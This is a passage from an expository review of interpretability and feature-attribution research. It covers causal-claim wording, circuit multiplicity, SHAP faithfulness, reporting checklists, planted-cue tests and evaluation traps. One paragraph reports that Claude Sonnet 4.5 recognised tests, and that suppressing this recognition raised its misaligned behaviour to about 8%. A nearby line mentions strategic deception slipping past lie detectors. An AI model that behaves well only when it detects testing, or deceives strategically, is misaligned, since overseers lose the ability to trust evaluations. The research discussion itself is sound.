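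Joshi and colleagues therefore endorse earlier advice by Heimersheim and Nanda to test a part both by restoring it in a failed run and by disrupting it in a successful one. Even a part that passes both tests may not be the only mechanism. If head A sends the name to head C, which sends it to the output, restoring either head repairs the answer and removing either one breaks it, so each head is both necessary and sufficient.

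### How often do claims go beyond the evidence?

Joshi and colleagues tried to count such claims in a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers about the insides of models. They compared the causal level of each claim's method with that of its wording. For methods, they classed training a classifier on activations as association and patching as intervention. For wording, they classed "is decodable from" as association, "mediates" as intervention, and "encodes" or "the circuit" as counterfactual. The wording was at a higher level than the method in 99 of the 185 claims they could score (53.5%).

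A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, made these judgements with human oversight. Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then classified the same claims using identical instructions. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Alpha was 0.66 for the level of the method. It was 0.56 for the level of the wording, which is the harder and more important half of the comparison, and this fell below the threshold of 0.6 they had set in advance. They also warn that the models learned from overlapping texts and could share biases. When Opus 4.5 repeated the task with the instructions given to all seven models, it found a gap in only 41.9% of claims.

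The result also depends on how literally you take conventional phrases. "The circuit" may just mean the circuit that the researchers found. Excluding the 12 claims whose gap depends only on such conventions lowers the share to 47%. The paper's annotation rules treat "encodes" as counterfactual, but its advice to authors lists "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. Experts who use the word in the weaker sense haven't overstated anything, though other readers may misunderstand them.

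Joshi and colleagues say that the figure measures how readers could interpret the wording, not what the papers' authors meant or whether their findings are right. They ask people not to cite it as evidence that the field's findings are "untrustworthy". The safest conclusion is that the field has no settled vocabulary for the strength of its causal claims. Lack of space in abstracts doesn't seem to be the cause, because the share was about 53% both in abstracts and elsewhere.

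In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) report a separate audit of 30 papers by two human coders. The coders looked for statements of the assumptions an experiment needs to support a causal claim, such as that patching one pathway doesn't activate another. None of the papers appeared to have a section on such assumptions, and between 19 and 26 offered a performance measure instead. However, the coders read only abstracts and basic details such as titles and venues, and an abstract would rarely mention such a section. A smaller audit is more convincing because it also searched the main texts. It found no such section in any of ten papers, although six discussed their assumptions in part.

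### One behaviour, nine descriptions

Even if researchers word their claims carefully, a different analysis of the same model might lead them to a different claim. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) measures how often this happens. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file compatible descriptions of the same behaviour.

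The model was GPT-2 small, and the task was to complete sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to" with the right name. Analysts explain such behaviour by searching for a circuit, a subset of the model's 32,491 internal connections that accounts for it. Mahale varied seven choices in the search:

- how to score the connections
- how to remove the ones left out
- how to corrupt the prompts used for comparison
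- how to measure a circuit's performance
- how strict a threshold to apply
- which version of the prompt to use
- which sample of prompts to draw

Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before running the main experiment. One scoring method crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations. More than half of these produced no circuit that met the threshold, so 7,561 circuits remained.

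A fixed computer rule then turned each circuit into a statement. The main version records which layers dominate the circuit (early, middle or late) and how widely it is spread (sparse, moderate or distributed). Mahale deliberately didn't use a language model for this step, since its own variation would have mixed with the variation between circuits. If $n_c$ of the $N$ circuits produce statement $c$, the chance that two different analyses disagree is

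$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The result was 73.2%. If all nine statements had been equally common, it would have been about 89%. The most common statement, which applied to 41.1% of the circuits, was that the behaviour is distributed and in early layers. The next most common, at 28.5%, was that it is sparse and in late layers. Two people who each read only one of these reports would come away with different views of both where the behaviour is and how widely it is spread.

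Much of this conflict comes from the size of the circuits. All 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 connections led to the most common statement, while 2,492 circuits had only ten connections. A circuit with ten connections and one with thousands can be concentrated in different layers without either being wrong. The smallest circuits also completed the task correctly only about half the time, so many researchers wouldn't accept them as explanations. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and considered only the layers, the disagreement fell to 27.1%. Random circuits of the same size disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the search finds something real.

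A disagreement of 27% is still too high for an official document that is supposed to locate a behaviour. A rule that fixed only one of the seven choices would not solve the problem either, because fixing the most influential one, the performance measure, only reduced the disagreement from 73.2% to 59.4%. The study covers one task and one small model from 2019. Mahale has planned a replication on a second model but has not yet run it.

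### Do SHAP scores predict the effect of editing a feature?

Attribution methods can also score the learned features of a sparse autoencoder. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) compares such scores with the effects of editing those features. Xie and Al-Moubayed used GPT-2 small, an autoencoder with 32,768 features, and sentences from film reviews. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict a sentence's sentiment from its features, and calculated each feature's average SHAP score for the probe's output. Then they strengthened one feature at a time inside GPT-2 and measured how much this shifted the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

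The table gives rank correlations over 116 features, where 1 means the scores rank the features exactly as the edits do and 0 means no relationship. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correcting for the number of tests.

| Probe | Score | Match with size of effect | Match with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP | 0.26* | −0.05 |
| Linear | The probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41* |
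| Neural network | SHAP | 0.28* | −0.16 |
| Neural network | Integrated Gradients | 0.28* | −0.05 |

SHAP scores were therefore a modest guide to which features had large effects, but almost no guide to whether strengthening a feature would make GPT-2 more positive or more negative. For the neural-network probe, the attribution methods agreed much better with each other (0.42 to 0.80) than with the measured effects, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that their scores identify the features with large effects.

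The mismatch arises partly because the scores explain the probe, while the edits test GPT-2. A probe can use information that GPT-2 doesn't use to predict the next word.

Averaging is another reason, and it makes the result for direction less surprising. For a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its weight times the difference between its average activation in the test sentences and in the baseline sentences. Both sets came from the same collection of reviews, so this difference is mostly chance. With a weight of 2, a test average of 0.51 and a baseline average of 0.50, the score is $2 \times 0.01 = 0.02$. A different baseline sample that averages 0.52 would make it −0.02. The sign of such a score can't reliably show direction, even if the score for every sentence is right.

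Scores for single sentences are a fairer test. Among the features active in a sentence, these scores correlated with the direction of the effect at an average of 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network. These correlations are higher than those for the averaged scores on the same test, but still too weak to predict which way an edit will push the model.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove more generally that observed activations don't determine what an edit will do. Activations only show how the model responds to natural variation, and an edit can push them in a direction that never occurs naturally. In one example, Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a discovery method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the 23rd-ranked feature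 raised that probability from 34.9% to 40.3%. The researchers picked this example after seeing their results, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

Across four models, gradients correctly predicted whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for probes. The probes scored below 50% partly because a prediction of no effect counted as wrong. They read only the last token, and many of the features were active only earlier in the text. But when the researchers strengthened features to five times their highest observed level, most of the predictions from gradients were badly wrong.

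Scores for internal parts can, in some settings, predict which parts have large effects when edited. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), a study of a vision model, editing the features with the highest attribution scores changed the target by 7.70 on average, compared with 0.23 for random active features and 0.01 for the lowest-scoring features. The edits to the top features were also larger, but their effect per unit of edit size was still about ten times that of random features.

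### Is it enough that a method works?

Some researchers think the field should worry less about what internal parts represent. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that researchers should judge methods by their success on proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks chosen to track progress towards a more important goal. Success on a good proxy would convince you that you had made progress towards that goal.

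They base this partly on their own experience. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which researchers were improving by making them reproduce activations more accurately, and found it hard to say what the improvements meant. They learned more from specific tasks. For example, they had expected classifiers built on autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this turned out to be mostly false.

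Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out other explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the real goal. They see the failure on unfamiliar data as support for their view, because the training data hadn't determined which features should carry over. Researchers discovered this problem through a proxy task, though they could perhaps have predicted it from theory.

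The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Nanda and colleagues themselves warn that a lie detector could score perfectly on a test by catching explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" and still miss strategic deception. They recommend constantly looking for ways a proxy could diverge from the goal, which is an informal version of what Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state precisely.

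Their main success story also shows why the interpretation still matters. Anthropic's tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model was good at recognising when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with that recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The edit had that effect whatever the direction represents. But treating the 8% as behaviour that the tests had missed assumes that the edit mainly removed the model's awareness of being tested. If it also weakened the model's restraint, the edit could have caused some of the bad behaviour.

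## How can a claim about what a model uses be stated and tested?

To tell whether an edit removed a model's awareness of being tested or weakened its restraint, researchers first have to work out what each possibility predicts. The same is true for claims about words and other input features. Two papers from July 2026 offer checklists for this, one mainly about attribution scores and the other mainly about claims.

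### What to write down

Sarpong and Commey propose ten things that any study using attribution scores should report. They illustrate the list with a credit-risk model built from decision trees. The last column shows what each item mainly settles.

| Item | Entry for the credit model | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | One applicant's probability of default | Meaning of the number |
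| 2. Features, and any processing before display | 14 columns of a table | Meaning of the number |
| 3. Baseline | 1,000 rows of training data | Meaning of the number |
| 4. Value function | Independent filling | Meaning of the number |
| 5. Path or sampling strategy | TreeSHAP's exact method | Computation |
| 6. Axioms that hold | Completeness, symmetry and others | Mathematical guarantees |
| 7. Approximation error and random seeds | None, since the method is exact | Computation |
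| 8. Sanity check | Scores change when the model's parameters are randomised | Whether the scores depend on the model |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | Infidelity of 0.012 | Quality of the scores |
| 10. Known weaknesses | Income and debt-to-income ratio are correlated (0.71) | What not to conclude |

Infidelity is the average squared error when attribution scores are used to predict how random noise changes the output. Sarpong and Commey ask for at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, though their credit example includes only a measure of faithfulness.

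Changing any of items 1 to 4 changes what the score measures. Items 5 and 7 mostly concern how the software computed the score, although for Integrated Gradients the path also affects what the score means. Only item 10 deals directly with interpretation, and it is a warning. The list has no item for the conclusion itself, so a bank could fill in all ten without saying whether it wants to check the model for discrimination or find out which applicants the model would approve if they had less debt. Sarpong and Commey call the list a proposal, not an agreed standard, so an eleventh item could be added to state the claim.

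Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) pay more attention to the claim in *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*. Under their five-point checklist, a paper should define precisely what its explanations are for, make claims that some experiment could refute, test faithfulness in a way that fits its aim, describe a concrete use, and try the explanations out on the people who would use them. Their example of a good definition is that of a counterfactual explanation, which anyone with access to the model can test by checking whether the proposed change alters the prediction.

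Of 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024, 77% proposed a new method, but only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the papers. The researchers checked 25 of its answers and agreed with 22, so its true rate of agreement with them could be between about 70% and 96%. This leaves a lot of uncertainty about a figure as low as 11%, but the gap between 11% and 77% is too large to be due to chance.

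They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners. Fifteen said they didn't know how to check the quality of an explanation, yet 26 said that explanations had helped them at least moderately. Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that research on explanations can't postpone definitions as deep learning did. Deep learning methods worked long before anyone had a theory of them, but progress was clear because predictions became measurably more accurate. Research on explanations, they say, has no such signal. This argument is convincing for explanations that people use to justify decisions, but weaker for debugging, where a developer soon finds out whether a lead was any good.

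### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a report by the company Guide Labs on its own model, gives a definition of faithfulness that can serve as a test. The definition has two conditions, and both refer to a named set of interventions, such as deleting one word. Agreement means that the scores predict what each intervention does to the output. If $\Delta$ is the actual change and $\hat\Delta$ is the change that the scores imply, then

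$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$$

where $\xi$ is a tolerance that the researcher chooses. Validity means that the model encountered such altered inputs in training, so that its response to them isn't a guess about something unfamiliar.

In the OR model, each word has a Shapley value of ½ and an occlusion score of 0, which shows why we need to name the interventions. We can predict the effect of deleting several words by adding up their scores.

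| Intervention | Actual drop in output | Drop implied by Shapley values | Drop implied by occlusion scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "great" | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Delete both words | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the Shapley values agree with the model when both words are deleted but not when only one is. The reverse is true of the occlusion scores. Calling either method "faithful" is therefore incomplete without specifying the deletion it is faithful to, such as deleting one word.

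Guide Labs argues that gradient methods generally fail on agreement because people care about larger changes than a gradient describes. It also argues that SHAP and occlusion fail on validity because the blanks and random words they insert are unlike anything in the training data. These are fair criticisms of common practice, but they also depend on which interventions are chosen. A gradient agrees with the model for small enough changes, and an occlusion score agrees exactly with the deletion that defines it.

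The company's remedy is to train the model on text in which a special mask token hides some of the words. The model can then handle masked words, which satisfies the validity condition. But it has learned to treat the mask as a hidden word, not as the absence of a word. If you mask "not" in "not good", the model's output may still reflect the possibility that the hidden word is "not". The score therefore measures the effect of hiding the word, and a claim about deleting it would need a separate test.

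Guide Labs also separates these conditions from whether a human label is right. Suppose part of a model is labeled "sports" but also encodes information about gender. Even if the scores could predict the effect of every edit to that part, someone who read the label would misunderstand what an edit had changed. Similarly, a test on input words can confirm that a director's name affects a verdict without showing whether the model responds to the director's reputation, gender or nationality.

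### Is a large Shapley value statistical evidence?

Statisticians usually decide whether a variable matters by testing a null hypothesis, and *SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) connects such tests to Shapley values. Each test takes a model whose output lies between 0 and 1 and holds some set of features $C$ at their actual values. The output is $\tilde t$ when the remaining features vary at random in ways that fit $C$, and $t$ when feature $j$ also keeps its actual value. The null hypothesis is that $t$ and $\tilde t$ have the same distribution, so fixing $j$ makes no difference.

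To test this, you draw $t$ once and $\tilde t$ many times, say $K$. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of draws with } \tilde t \ge t}{K + 1}$$

A small p-value means the output with feature $j$ was higher than nearly all the outputs without it. To detect a feature that lowers the output, you run the same test on one minus the output.

The link to Shapley values takes one short argument. Let $\gamma$ be the average of $t - \tilde t$, which is feature $j$'s contribution when it joins the set $C$. The difference can't exceed 1 and is positive only when $t > \tilde t$, so $\gamma$ can't exceed the probability that $t > \tilde t$. With many draws, the average p-value is close to the probability that $\tilde t \ge t$, and therefore

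$$\text{average } p \le 1 - \gamma$$

The Shapley value $\phi$ averages $\gamma$ over all the sets $C$. Teneggi and colleagues combine the separate tests by averaging their p-values with the same weights and doubling the result, which keeps the combined test valid even though the separate tests depend on each other. This gives

$$\text{average combined } p \le 2(1 - \phi)$$

A Shapley value must be at least 0.975 to guarantee an average p-value of 0.05 or less, and scores are rarely that high. For a score of 0.48, like the one for "memorable", the upper limit on the average p-value is 1.04, which rules out nothing because p-values cannot exceed 1.

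Teneggi and colleagues open with a patient whose age, blood pressure, weight and height have Shapley values of 0.30, 0.15, 0.35 and 0.20, and ask which of these a doctor should be told about. The theorem can't answer this, because its limit is 1.3 even for weight, which has the largest value. They acknowledge this and call contributions in the middle range "noninformative".

A middling score doesn't show that the feature is unimportant, either, because the theorem gives only an upper limit. Suppose the output is always 0.50 without a feature and 0.51 with it. The contribution is 0.01, but every draw without the feature is lower, so with 99 draws the p-value is also 0.01. The test checks whether there is any effect, however small, while a Shapley value measures the average size of the effect. Running the test is therefore more useful than inferring its result from the score, if you can sample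 realistic values for the missing features, which is often hard.

Even a clear rejection supports only the claim that the feature affects the output in combination with at least one set of the other features. It doesn't show that the prediction would change without the feature.

### What do confidence intervals add?

Features can be ranked by their average absolute SHAP score. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, show how to calculate confidence intervals for this average and for the average squared score. Plugging an estimated model directly into the SHAP formula biases the result, so they add correction terms that remove most of the bias. The absolute value has a sharp corner at zero, so they also replace it with a smooth curve that approaches it as the amount of data grows.

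Their intervals describe the data rather than a fitted model, because the function they explain is the unknown true average outcome for people with given features, which any fitted model only approximates. A hospital could use such an interval to judge whether 2,000 patients are enough to estimate the average contribution of age to the risk of a disease. An auditor who wants to know how a particular bank's model uses age can't rely on one, because the model may differ from the true function in exactly the way that worries the auditor. If the model is fixed and its scores are exact, the auditor can use an ordinary confidence interval for an average over randomly chosen applicants.

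The interval doesn't change what a SHAP score means in either case. In the earlier suppressor variable example, age has no link with a disease but helps to correct blood pressure readings. The best possible prediction depends on age, so with enough data the interval for age would correctly exclude zero, but a reader who concluded that age is a risk factor would still be wrong. Whitehouse and colleagues must also assume that any combination of feature values could occur, which is false when one column copies another.

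### Planting a cue

Researchers can plant a cue that a model has to use, as Bastings and colleagues did with made-up tokens, and then check whether attribution scores are high for it. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2022) did this with photographs of birds in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*. They took pairs of similar species and replaced the labels at random, so that nothing in the original photographs could predict them. They then altered the photographs in one class, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring part of each one. Only the alteration now predicted the label, so a model with near-perfect accuracy must have relied on it.

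This test is convincing because the labels are random. If the birds had kept their original labels, an accurate model could have recognised the species and ignored the watermark, and a method that highlighted the bird would have been right.

Of 100 models, 70 reached an accuracy above 95%. Nearly all the credit should have gone to the altered region, but no method consistently put it there. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the credit on regions that covered 40% of the picture. The methods were often better at showing that a watermark was present than that a model had used its absence. They also didn't reliably find faint alterations, which are the ones a person is most likely to miss.

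In a test on beer reviews, researchers randomised the labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. The classifier was right more than 97% of the time. Its attention weights are internal numbers that people sometimes treat as attribution scores. Articles received 8.6% of the total weight and made up 7.9% of the words, so the weights picked out the articles barely better than chance.

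Zhou and Shah later ran similar tests on film reviews with three kinds of cue: a single inserted word, an inserted sentence, and replacements of common words throughout the review, such as "the" in place of "a". The table shows precision, the share of the top-ranked words that belonged to the cue.

| Method | Inserted word | Inserted sentence | Replacements throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
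| Integrated Gradients | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| SHAP | 0.98 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Occlusion | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Random ranking | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

So a method that finds a single suspicious word perfectly can miss most of a cue that is spread over many words. Occlusion probably does badly on the replacements because each one is redundant. If twenty words each reveal the label, deleting one changes little, so its low occlusion score is correct. The test counts that score as an error because it is meant to identify the words the model could use, not the ones it needed.

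Zhou, Booth and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before analysing a real model. The developer first trains a model that must use a known feature and checks that the planned method highlights it. This is good advice, and it takes little compute for small models. But a successful dry run only shows that the method can find that kind of cue in that kind of model, and someone has to think of the cue first.

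### How tests mislead

Most evaluations use a measure that is easier to obtain instead of planting anything. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (Ju, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes three ways this goes wrong.

Human judgement about which words matter can be a misleading test of what a model uses. Ju and colleagues trained a model on multiple-choice questions about short texts, then removed the questions and left only the texts and the options. The model gave the same answer as before in 64% of cases. A person asked to mark the important words would mark some in the question, so an attribution method that ignored the question would score badly against those marks even when it described the model correctly.

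Another mistake is to judge an attribution method with a test that is effectively a second attribution method. If a deletion test removes only the top-scoring word, the fall in output is that word's occlusion score, so the test favors methods that resemble occlusion. The researchers compared occlusion with Marg, which averages over other words that could plausibly replace a word, and HEDGE, which scores a phrase by blanking out the rest of the sentence. They found that they could make any of the three win by changing how the test removes words.

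| Method | Test deletes top words | Test replaces top words with plausible ones | Test blanks out unimportant words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | **0.541** | 0.378 | 0.935 |
| Marg | 0.477 | **0.391** | 0.928 |
| HEDGE | 0.466 | 0.324 | **0.978** |

Higher is better in every column, and each method scores best on the test that most resembles it, so the best score in one column doesn't prove that a method is faithful in general. But a claim that deleting the highlighted words will lower the output should be tested by deleting them, so Ju and colleagues go too far when they conclude that researchers shouldn't use such tests for quantitative comparisons at all.

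The last trap is to assume that attribution scores should be stable whenever the prediction is. When replacing a few words with synonyms changes the scores but not the prediction, researchers sometimes blame the attribution method. But the model may be relying on different words. Ju and colleagues showed this with a sentiment model that first selects about 20% of the words and then sees only those, so the words it used are known. They searched for synonyms that would change the selection but not the prediction. For 32% of the sentences, they found a version that changed 10% of the words and had no selected words in common with the original. An attribution method whose scores stayed the same would have been wrong about those sentences.

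Deletion tests also run into trouble when researchers use them to compare models. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, show this with two linear models that each have four features, all equal to 1. The weights are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 in one model and 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 in the other. In a linear model like this, the weights are the correct scores. Removing features from the highest-scoring down and averaging the total fall after each step gives

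$$\tfrac14(0.4 + 0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0) = 0.75 \qquad\qquad \tfrac14(0.7 + 0.9 + 1.0 + 1.0) = 0.90$$

The second model gets the better result because it relies on fewer features, even though both explanations are perfect. On the same short reviews, the highest achievable result averaged about 0.3 for one real language model and 0.8 for another, so a result of 0.25 is nearly as good as possible for the former and poor for the latter. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading conferences that compared models in this way.

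Their remedy is to find the best and worst results that any ranking of the features could achieve for a given model and input, and to report where the actual result falls between them:

$$\text{normalised result} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{worst}}{\text{best} - \text{worst}}$$

Both linear models then score 1. On five datasets of longer texts, normalising often changed the ranking of models by how faithfully they were explained, but mostly preserved the ranking of methods within each model. On news articles, for example, the correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.25 for models and 0.90 for methods. Earlier comparisons of methods on a single model may well still hold, but comparisons between models should be rechecked. The search takes about a minute for a text of 100 words and ten minutes for one of 512.

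Zhou and Shah concluded in 2022 that if a deletion test defines a good explanation, the ranking that scores best on the test could itself serve as the explanation. A program can search for that ranking directly, instead of relying on LIME or SHAP to produce a good one. Their program builds the ranking one word at a time and keeps the 100 most promising partial rankings at each step. On a measure that combines removing the top words and keeping only the top words, it scored 0.720, compared with 0.649 for LIME and 0.578 for SHAP, and it was slightly faster than LIME. Two other tests require no search, because occlusion is provably the best possible method for them.

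Zhou and Shah found few signs that a ranking made to pass one test is good at nothing else. Their rankings did reasonably well on most other measures and were about as good as existing methods at finding planted cues, so they recommend the program to practitioners. The exception was a test of whether the output rises steadily as words are put back into the sentence, from least to most important. A random ranking beat every method on that test, including theirs. They attribute this to a flaw in the test.

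Their recommendation makes sense if people describe the result accurately. The program finds an order of words for which removing the top ones lowers the output a lot and keeping them preserves it, which is a clear claim about the model. But because the program was built to score high on this test, a high score is no longer evidence that the explanation is faithful in a wider sense. Planted cues are harder to exploit because the method has no access to the answer.

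### One claim from start to finish

This example, including its results, is invented. A developer notices that directors' names often get high SHAP scores in a model that classifies the sentiment of film reviews, and suspects that the model relies on those names. To test this, the developer has to decide four things before seeing any results.

- **Meaning.** The model relies on the name in a review if changing only the name changes the probability of a positive verdict by more than 0.1.
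- **Population.** The claim covers all reviews on one website that name exactly one director.
- **Intervention.** A program replaces every mention of the director with another director's name, drawn at random from a list of 200. It matches the director's gender so that words such as "she" still fit.
- **Threshold.** The claim stands if the model relies on the name in more than 20% of these reviews, allowing for sampling error.

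These choices define the estimand, but others would be just as legitimate. For example, someone who cares about verdicts rather than probabilities would count how often the verdict flips, because a review is still classified as positive when its probability falls from 0.95 to 0.84. The 20% figure is also a judgement, but it makes it possible for the claim to fail.

Swapping names has an advantage over deleting them, because deletion can leave a broken sentence that ends at "directed by", and the model might respond to the broken sentence rather than the missing name. A review with a different name is still an ordinary review, even if it credits the wrong person with the film, so the swap comes close to meeting the validity condition without any special training.

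The scores are used only to suggest directors' names as a candidate. The developer then draws 1,000 new reviews at random from the population, without looking at their scores. Choosing reviews in which the name scored highly would probably raise the rate, and the result would apply only to such reviews. The test needs 2,000 runs of the model, one for each original and one for each altered copy.

Suppose 312 outputs move by more than 0.1. The rate is 31.2%, with a 95% confidence interval of

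$$0.312 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.312 \times 0.688}{1000}} \approx 0.312 \pm 0.029$$

or about 28% to 34%. The whole interval is above 20%, so the claim stands. The developer can now write:

> Replacing the director's name with another drawn at random from our list changes the model's probability of a positive verdict by more than 0.1 in about 31% of this site's reviews that name one director (95% interval 28% to 34%).

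This is longer than "the model relies on directors' names", but a colleague could repeat the test and get a different answer, which is the point of writing it this way. Two shorter sentences go beyond the result:

- "In the other 69% of reviews, the model ignores the director's name." Each review had only one replacement, and a different name might have moved the output. A change of 0.09 doesn't count as reliance here, but it isn't zero.
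- "The model favours films by famous directors." The test counted rises and falls together and didn't compare famous names with obscure ones. The model might instead react to names that suggest a nationality, or to rare names that the software splits into many pieces.

Swapping actors' names as well would show whether the effect is specific to directors. If those swaps change the output just as often, the claim about directors is still true, but a developer who removed only directors' names from the training data would fix just part of the problem.

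The developer can also use the 1,000 reviews to check how far to trust the scores for this purpose. Suppose the director's name has a SHAP score above 0.1 or below −0.1 in 400 of them, and 250 of those 400 are among the 312 where the swap mattered. Flagging those 400 reviews would include 80% of the affected ones, but 150 of the 400, or 37.5%, would be false alarms. That may be good enough for choosing which reviews a person should look at, but the developer would do better to swap the name in a particular review and check the result before telling its reviewer that the name affected the verdict.
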